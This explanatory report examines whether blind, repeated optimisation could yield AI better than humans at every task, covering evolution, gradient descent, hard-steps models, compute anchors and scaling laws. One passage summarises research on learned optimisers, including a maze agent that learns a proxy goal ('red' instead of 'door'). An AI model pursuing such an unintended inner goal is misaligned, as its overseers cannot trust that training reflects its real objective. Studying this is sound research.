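# Can blind, repeated optimisation produce systems that outperform humans at every task?

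## What the question asks

Iterated optimisation means repeatedly making a small change to a system, measuring how well it scores, and keeping the change if the score improves. Natural selection does this to living things. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence, works in a very similar way on neural networks, which are large webs of adjustable numbers. Neither process follows a design for what it produces, yet natural selection produced the human brain, and gradient descent has produced programs that write software and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about whether enough repetition, over enough data, would produce machines that outperform people at every task.

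The target of an optimisation process is the quantity it improves. In natural selection, the target is reproductive success. In training a neural network, it is usually prediction error or some kind of reward. A process can have a target in this sense without any intention.

### Selection

Offspring differ a little from their parents and can pass on some of those differences. Individuals whose differences help them leave more offspring pass those differences on to more of the next generation.

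A simple example of blind, repeated optimisation uses a string of ten bits, scored by its number of ones. Each step flips one bit at random and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. Otherwise, it restores the old string. The string 0110100101, for example, scores 5. Flipping the third bit gives 0100100101, which scores 4, so the old string stays. Flipping the first bit gives 1110100101, which scores 6, so the new string replaces the old one.

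In *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, Doerr (2018) works out how long this procedure takes. Random guessing produces ten ones once in 1,024 tries on average. With selection, starting from a string with five zeros, the chance that a random flip hits a remaining zero is 5/10 at first, then 4/10, and so on down to 1/10. The average wait is therefore 10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1, or about 23 steps. The gap widens quickly with length. For a hundred bits, guessing takes about 10³⁰ tries, while selection starting from a half-finished string takes about 450.

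All of that saving comes from partial credit. Suppose the score were 1 for ten ones and 0 for everything else. Every failing string would then be as good as every other, the string would wander aimlessly, and selection would do no better than guessing. (The toy is also kinder than nature in one respect, since it has a finished string to reach. Living things have no finished design to match, and what counts in each generation is who leaves offspring now.)

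### Gradient descent

Gradient descent reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the system's output is. Before each step, the computer calculates which direction of change lowers the loss. Suppose the system consists of a single number w, and its loss is (w − 3)². The slope of the loss is then 2(w − 3). Each step subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope, here 0.1, from w.

| Current w | Slope there | Next w |
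|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −4.8 | 1.08 |
| 1.08 | −3.84 | 1.464 |

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps w is about 2.97. The update uses only the slope at the current value of w and never plans a route to 3, whereas a student would set the slope to zero and solve for w. If the step size is 1.1 instead of 0.1, w jumps from 0 to 6.6, then back to −1.32, and nothing in the rule stops it from landing further from 3 every time.

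The two loops are closer relatives than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a neural network that learns by mutation alone. Their procedure adds a small random number, of typical size σ, to every weight (the adjustable numbers x in the network). If the loss U falls, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutation stays only with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. For very small mutations, they proved, the weights then move according to

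dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise,

where ∇U is the slope of the loss in every direction at once. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 and some jitter, and the jitter cancels out over many runs. Under the stricter rule of the bit string, which rejects every change for the worse, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its size no longer depends on the steepness. Applied to the example above with σ = 0.1, that rule carries w towards 3 by about 0.04 a step, so the trip takes some 75 steps.

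The proof shows that a process with no access to the slope can end up following it, which is a fair reason to discuss evolution and gradient descent together. But it covers only a single network with mutating weights, not populations that exchange material or mutations that change the network's layout, so it falls well short of showing that biological evolution is gradient descent.

### From one number to a language model

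A modern network has billions of weights in place of the single w, and the computer nudges all of them at every step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers later use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer.

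Engineers pick these targets largely because a computer can measure them. The things people want from the model, such as good advice or sound research, are harder to measure, so the targets serve as proxies for them.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it met while the optimiser was shaping it. Generalisation is good performance on cases or tasks that were not in the training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a system can do well in training without generalising as intended. An agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to something red. Both habits earned full marks in training, so the score could not show which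 one the agent had learned. "Every task" includes many tasks outside any training distribution, and for those the training score is at best indirect evidence of how well a system will perform.

### Two readings of blindness

A "process with no model of its own goals" could mean an optimiser that has no such model, or one whose products have none. The question here is about the first kind, a blind optimiser, which has no representation of its goal and cannot look ahead.

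Gradient descent is a less simple case because the formula for the loss is in the training code, where anyone can read the number 3 in the worked example. But the update step receives only −6, then −4.8, then −3.84. Gradient descent uses a slope as well as a score, which is more information than natural selection has, but neither shows where the slope leads or what the finished system is for.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most organisms, such as plants, don't either; they follow rules of thumb that selection has left in place. The human brain, by contrast, compares possible plans and chooses among them by its own standards, so people do things with no precedent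 in their evolutionary history, such as building computers or deciding to have no children.

A blind optimiser can produce a system that plans ahead, as evolution did with humans. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. But one existing case is enough to show that a blind process need not produce a blind system. It gives no reason to expect foresight from every such system, and whether trained networks acquire goals of their own is a separate, empirical question. The intuition that something so dumb could never outwit people gets much of its force from confusing the outer loop, which shapes the system, with the inner loop, which is the learning or planning that the finished system does. The outer loop may be slow and blind even when the inner loop is neither.

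### What "every task" means

In this report, general superiority means outperforming humans at every task. The nearest published definition comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), a survey that asked AI researchers when machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any respect in which being human is itself the advantage, such as eligibility for a jury. The claim would be false by definition without some such exclusion, but it still covers physical work.

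Other definitions are less demanding. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect several in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", a standard that a system could meet while failing at a large minority of jobs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people have. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also include a more demanding standard, which requires a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This covers nearly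 everything a person can do remotely at a computer, but not hands-on work such as plumbing and nursing.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June, defines two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, though its authors expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them already. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that exceeds large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. The report compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology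 because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and give it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues loosely base these terms on a mathematical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. An agent can have a very high average and still do poorly at particular tasks, and they accept that real systems may remain uneven across tasks. Their definition of ASI is therefore stricter than general superiority in one way, since the system must beat whole organisations, and slightly looser in another, since "virtually all" allows exceptions that "every" does not.

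Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would exist by 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the same survey, the date for a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" was 2116.

### How strong a claim?

People who say that blind optimisation will surpass humans may mean that it can in principle, that present methods will if developers continue with them, or that enough optimisation towards any target will. Each claim needs different evidence.

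Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a short argument for the in-principle version in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and people can use gradient descent without understanding intelligence either. This supports the possibility of building minds like ours, but showing that systems could outperform people at every task takes a further argument. The in-principle version is also nearly empty if time is unlimited, because random guessing would eventually produce a program that beats people at everything, if such a program exists. The claim is informative only if it limits the time or computation allowed.

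The claim about present methods covers only pretraining, reinforcement learning and their known extensions, with the data and computing power that developers can obtain. Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near the human level, but they also say it is unclear whether today's approach is enough to reach AGI, let alone ASI. These views are compatible because the present methods might stall where some other blind process would succeed.

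The any-target version is the strongest, and the bit string shows how it could fail. If the score counted ones among only the first five bits, selection would soon set those five to one, but the last five would keep flipping because flips there wouldn't affect the score. They would still be random after a million more steps. Anyone who holds this version has to argue that real targets are different, perhaps because doing well enough at something as broad as predicting text requires every ability. If that argument fails, the claim about present methods could still be true, since developers choose their targets and can change them.

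Accounts of catastrophic risk rely on the idea that AI can become highly capable without anyone understanding or choosing what was built. If building a superhuman system required a theory of intelligence, its builders would presumably know a good deal about what they had made. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why does gradient descent matter?* that gradient descent gives engineers "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer", and that engineers' expertise is far more in the process of growing a system than in the system itself. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Many people share the worry. More than 70,000 have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, promoted in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence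 until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support, and it lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general superiority could also pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

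## The argument from evolution

The human brain is the only known case of a blind process reaching human-level ability, so the argument that another such process could do the same usually starts there. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts it in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.
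3. So, unless something stops them, they will.

"Before long" means within centuries, and disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention might stop people from succeeding. The argument depends mostly on line 2. The reasoning is that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should be able to achieve the same result much faster. A critic could reply that evolution had supernatural help, enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about evolution. Doubts about miracles and luck then count against line 1, which he still finds plausible. The doubt about luck is the hardest to dismiss.

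Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact differently in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*. Chalmers counts human insight as an advantage over evolution, whereas they argue that people can build superhuman AI without such insight, as natural selection produced human intelligence without it. Their argument is closer to the question of blind optimisation, but its conclusion is weaker. It removes lack of insight as an obstacle and leaves open whether gradient descent has whatever else natural selection had, such as a billion years to work.

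### Beyond the human level

Neither argument shows by itself that systems could exceed human ability. To get there, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Nor is copying a brain neuron by neuron, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent has to hold that humans happen to be at a limit of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, or that the human ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe any of these.

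Biology also gives some reasons to doubt that human intelligence is near the limit of what is possible. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on how much computation "transformative AI" might need, cites an estimate that each connection between neurons carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Computer chips switch billions of times a second. A data centre can also use far more power and space than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that extra intelligence can require more energy and slow an animal's early development. Selection stops adding intelligence once these disadvantages outweigh the benefits, even if greater intelligence is possible.

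Evolution has also had little time to shape the abilities that distinguish humans from other animals. The human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago, in the last one per cent of the time since neurons first appeared, and language is probably much younger.

This evidence makes it unlikely that humans are the most intelligent systems physically possible. But it is better evidence about speed and size than about quality of thought, since a brain that ran a thousand times faster would still make the same mistakes.

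### Observation selection

Chalmers's argument assumes that human intelligence was not a fluke, which is harder to defend than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. Under "Hard Intelligence", there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. But the inhabitants of that planet would also find that evolution had produced them, as people do here. This is an observation selection effect, because anyone who studies the evolutionary record must be on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

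How much this damages the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One person learns that their room is one of the first ten. How likely should they think it is that the coin landed heads?

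Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), they should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence of the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

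The self-indication assumption (SIA) is almost enough on its own to save the evolutionary argument. If easy evolution yields 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as hard evolution does, SIA multiplies the odds of the easy scenario by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic evidence could outweigh that. Even if the other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars on the easy one to win a cent. Some people will take this as a reason to distrust the rule. The same reasoning makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided the probability of this was not zero to begin with.

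Under SSA, by contrast, if the comparison is with all evolved intelligent beings, human existence alone is no evidence about how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, because every such being finds that it did. The evidence has to come from things that observers could have failed to find.

Intelligence has also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools as well. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. People would be here to ask the question whether or not crows were clever, so our existence doesn't explain why they are. If evolving that level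 of intelligence from a primitive nervous system took extraordinary luck, it would be surprising for several lineages on one planet to have had it.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves list gaps in the inference. All these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, so a lucky accident before their lineages split would have helped all of them. An octopus's brain might work in a way that doesn't scale up to human thought, much as a chess program doesn't. We also have no second example of human-level intelligence, though this is weaker evidence against the inference than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may keep others from following.

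### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is the other source of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear is close to the total time for which Earth can support life. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be linked to the life of the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, it should have appeared on a far younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, it never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it tends to evolve late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that human evolution depended on a few hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable.

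If n such steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the rare planets that complete the steps within their habitable time T, the last step comes on average at nT/(n + 1), with the others spread evenly before it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, considers the case in which humans arrived 0.8 of the way through Earth's habitable life, which fits n = 4.

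The even spacing holds no matter how hard each step is. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, the rare people who succeed open it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone slower runs out of time.

The model also limits how lucky Earth can have been. With about 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that would complete n hard steps as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is about a fifth for seven steps, but about one in three billion for a hundred. So Earth's history could include a few extremely unlikely steps, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lines split, because several hard steps rarely occur in so short a time.

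Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that the model is needed. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think each was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without trace, or the first to succeed may have filled the niche and prevented others from evolving it later.

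Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because Earth could not support them earlier. People need a little over half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans appeared soon after they could live here. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it.

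Watson keeps the hard steps but accepts that the planet changes slowly. Once he allows for about 1.5 billion years in which the next step could not yet happen, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. He counts the combination of traits that makes humans distinctive as one of these hard steps, since he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres made by living things on other planets. Such atmospheres should be extremely rare if photosynthesis was a hard step, whereas many long-lived planets with life should have them if there are no hard steps.

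Only some of these evolutionary steps matter for machines. Engineers do not have to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell, so those steps could have been extremely improbable without making artificial intelligence any harder to build. The step from clever animals to people matters most, and the two sides disagree about it. Mills and colleagues think that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our species may have driven the others to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom, writing before this exchange, judged that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gave the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support. The newer work makes it a little less likely that human intelligence required very improbable steps, but it does not rule out that the last step was lucky.

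### What the search cost

Even without much luck, natural selection acted on a great many animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to simulate this process. They multiply 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then multiply by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. (Their own figures for computation per neuron give a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) Over the year, their stated range amounts to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

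Cotra's median estimate is about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplies the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the computation going on in all animals at any one time, about 10²⁵ operations per second. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her working for the second figure, in which she treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10²¹ individuals alive at once.

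The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's figure for evolution is 200 trillion times larger.

Developers may need far less computation than that. Much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution still produces mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether doing so would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of about 14 would bring 10⁴¹ down to the scale of present training runs.

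Other considerations increase the computation needed. Animals evolved in a world that already existed, whereas a simulation has to compute one, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would need to be very lifelike. Both totals also cover only one planet, so if Earth was lucky, a typical repeat would need proportionally more computation. Computer scientists have also proved that some evolutionary searches would take impossibly long.

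Cotra also considered a far smaller total, the computation a brain performs in one lifetime. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as many. Cotra doubted that either the evolution figure or the lifetime figure was the best guide. The evolution figure assumes that engineers have hardly improved on natural selection. For the lifetime figure, she allowed machines a thousand times a person's total, or 10²⁷ operations. She objected that if this were enough, companies could already have trained a transformative model cheaply or would soon be able to. The largest training runs are now within a factor of two of that amount.

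Ajeya Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 blog post, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the actual figure was nearer 200%. The evolution estimate, her highest, added little to the error because her lowest estimate roughly offset it.

### Evolution or childhood?

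The two biological totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so it matters a good deal whether training a network is more like evolving a brain or growing up with one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for the latter in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He argues that evolution built a learning algorithm and the brain then did the learning. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, training corresponds to a lifetime's learning, and the trained model corresponds to the way an adult thinks.

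Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves, as they have with every well-known one so far. The Wright brothers likewise took ideas from soaring birds but did not run an automated search through generations of aircraft. He thinks automated search suits programs that are quick to run and very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, but running just one can take weeks on a supercomputer, so searching through millions would take a huge amount of computing time.

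Byrnes accepts that people can build AGI. But if he is right, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is much weaker, because engineers would have to do what natural selection did blindly, and they would need to understand at least how learning works. Gradient descent would correspond to learning within a lifetime, so the fact that evolution produced brains would be poor evidence that gradient descent can. Chalmers's version of the argument is unaffected, since it never depended on the method. Shulman and Bostrom similarly distinguish inferring that the problem cannot be extremely hard from inferring that rerunning evolution on fast computers would solve it.

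One reply is that training can produce learners too. GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stayed fixed. It did this with an inner loop that gradient descent had found and nobody had written. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm of a sort, but doubts that it is the right sort for AGI. When people work on a hard problem, their brains keep changing, and later thoughts build on those changes. GPT-3's weights did not change after training, so it lost whatever it had worked out once the text left its context window.

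Training a neural network doesn't closely resemble either a human lifetime of learning or evolution. A network starts from random weights, so gradient descent has to produce some of what a baby inherits, such as the head start with faces and solid objects that Cotra thinks babies may have. But engineers provide the network's layout and learning rule, which evolution had to develop. If the biological totals are any guide to the computation needed to match a person, the amount is probably somewhere between them, which is a very wide range.

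### How far the argument reaches

Evolution produced human-level ability, so a blind process can do so with a finite amount of computation. This refutes the claim that it is impossible in principle. Repeating the process could take far more than 10⁴¹ operations if human-level ability evolved on Earth through unusual luck, or far fewer if engineers waste less computation than evolution did.

The argument from evolution does not support the idea that optimisation will produce human-level abilities whatever its target. The same selection for reproductive success that produced humans has acted on every living lineage since life began, and nearly all of them are still microbes, plants, worms or insects.

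Evolution also hasn't made any creature that is best at everything. Dogs have a better sense of smell than people, and chimpanzees climb better. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, but Chalmers warns that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems. Intelligence may therefore not be a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of, and a blind process could produce a machine that is far better than any person at mathematics but worse than most people at something else.

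## The argument from prediction at scale

Natural selection rewards reproduction, which most lineages have managed without much intelligence. Predicting text looks more demanding. People have written down a large share of what they know, including proofs, bug fixes and lab results, so a system that keeps getting better at predicting text should eventually have to learn much of what the writers knew. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this process. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which has built its models this way since the first GPT.

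### Scoring a guess

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, … the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability of token t given everything before it.

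Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the formula with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model that has read "I" might give "really" a probability of 0.1, then "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.04. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.22, and their average, 2.30, is the loss. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

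The same sum measures compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so likely tokens take fewer bits than unlikely ones. The three words together had a probability of one in a thousand, so they take about 10 bits, compared with 176 bits as ordinary text with spaces.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tried this with Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, on a megabyte of news articles published about a year after the models were released. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.02 bits for each 8-bit byte of news. A Qwen3 model with 600 million weights needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. The larger model needed 1.87 bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a language largely of his own.

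But whoever unpacks the file also needs the model, and even the small one takes up 600 megabytes. Greene estimates that, with the model included, it would beat zstd, a better compressor than gzip, only on collections of more than about 2.9 gigabytes. The sender can avoid transmitting the weights if both sides start from identical random weights and train identical copies of the model on the text as it is sent. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the losses during training, plus the length of a small program. Pretraining a model to a low loss quickly is therefore the same task as compressing its training text well.

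### Why a good guess might need understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. A detective novel presents its clues and suspects, and on the last page the detective announces that the murderer is … Grammar and style narrow the next word down to a name, but choosing the right name takes some grasp of the plot.

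The last line of a proof can work the same way. Suppose a text shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and ends "so the first 23 of them add up to". A model that has learned only which numbers are common in print might give 529 a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 on that token. A model that can square 23 might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. A model could also predict 529 by memorising the sentence, and models do memorise some of their training text. But developers usually train on at least twenty tokens for every weight, so the weights don't have room to store all the text, and a method that works for many sums takes less space than a long list of answers.

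This shows that understanding lowers the loss. It is less certain that training will produce understanding, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, a model that names the murderer with certainty, instead of dividing the probability equally among five suspects, reduces its loss on that one token by ln 5, or about 1.6, and its average loss over the book by about 0.00001. A model can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases.

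Supporters can answer that these abilities are useful in many other places. Keeping track of who knew what, for instance, helps a model predict dialogue throughout the book and in other novels. They can add that once a model has learned the easy regularities, further improvement has to come from harder ones. If so, the last few hundredths of the loss matter far more than the first few whole points, and a small fall in loss could come with a large gain in ability. This also makes the argument hard to test in advance, because the formula doesn't indicate which ability appears at which loss.

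### The bitter lesson

The historical case for relying on such a simple target comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held the programs back, and simpler methods overtook them as computers became cheaper. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, programs that used statistical methods beat those with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale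 without limit.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, work out how much learning can shorten the search for a solution when a computer can check the answer. Without learning, a universal search procedure of the kind developed by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff can solve any such task in at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialised program, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰. The base-2 logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from learning equals the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution, so twenty shared bits can make the search about a million times faster.

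On this account, predicting text can help with a task that nobody has written about, provided its solution reuses parts of what people have written. But the mathematics also implies that a system with unlimited computing power needs no learning, because it can try every possible solution. Achille and Soatto therefore warn that rising scores may come with less insight, and they propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead.

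The bitter lesson is a generalisation about which methods work best. It doesn't predict how capable they will become, and its cases come from fields with a clear measure of success. Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use huge amounts of computation but pointed out that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

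### A formula for scale

Sutton's essay gives no rate of improvement. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated one at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights. They fitted the loss to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because even a perfect predictor cannot know what someone will write next. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

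The paper's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. This takes roughly a hundred times the computation and halves the part of the loss that training can remove. Another hundredfold increase would roughly halve it again.

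Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* that these constants fitted the original data badly. They recovered the data points from a published chart and estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their unrounded constants, the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.89. The new floor of 1.82 is slightly above the 1.81 that the old formula predicted for the larger model, so on the corrected figures no amount of scale would reach 1.81.

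Developers could use such formulas to predict the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones, which made it reasonable to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. The formulas are only indirect evidence for general superiority over humans. They describe loss falling smoothly toward a floor, as long as there is more text to train on, and contain no term for ability. A model close to the floor would predict text almost as well as anything could. Whether it would also be better than people at everything depends on what text prediction requires, which the formulas don't show.

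### OpenAI's measurements

The leading companies kept their losses secret for years. Pachocki's November 2026 article gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the last column of the table below converts each one into the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token.

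| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| about 0.76 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, still to come | 50% |

A rise from 37% to 47% separates an early chatbot from a system that does new mathematics. The rise looks small, but the gains multiply with each token, so over a thousand tokens a fall of 0.23 in the loss makes the correct text 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable. The figures fit the idea that a small part of the loss contains most of the difficult reasoning, but they are weak evidence for it because OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both. When the chart came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Don't Worry About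 the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his remark.

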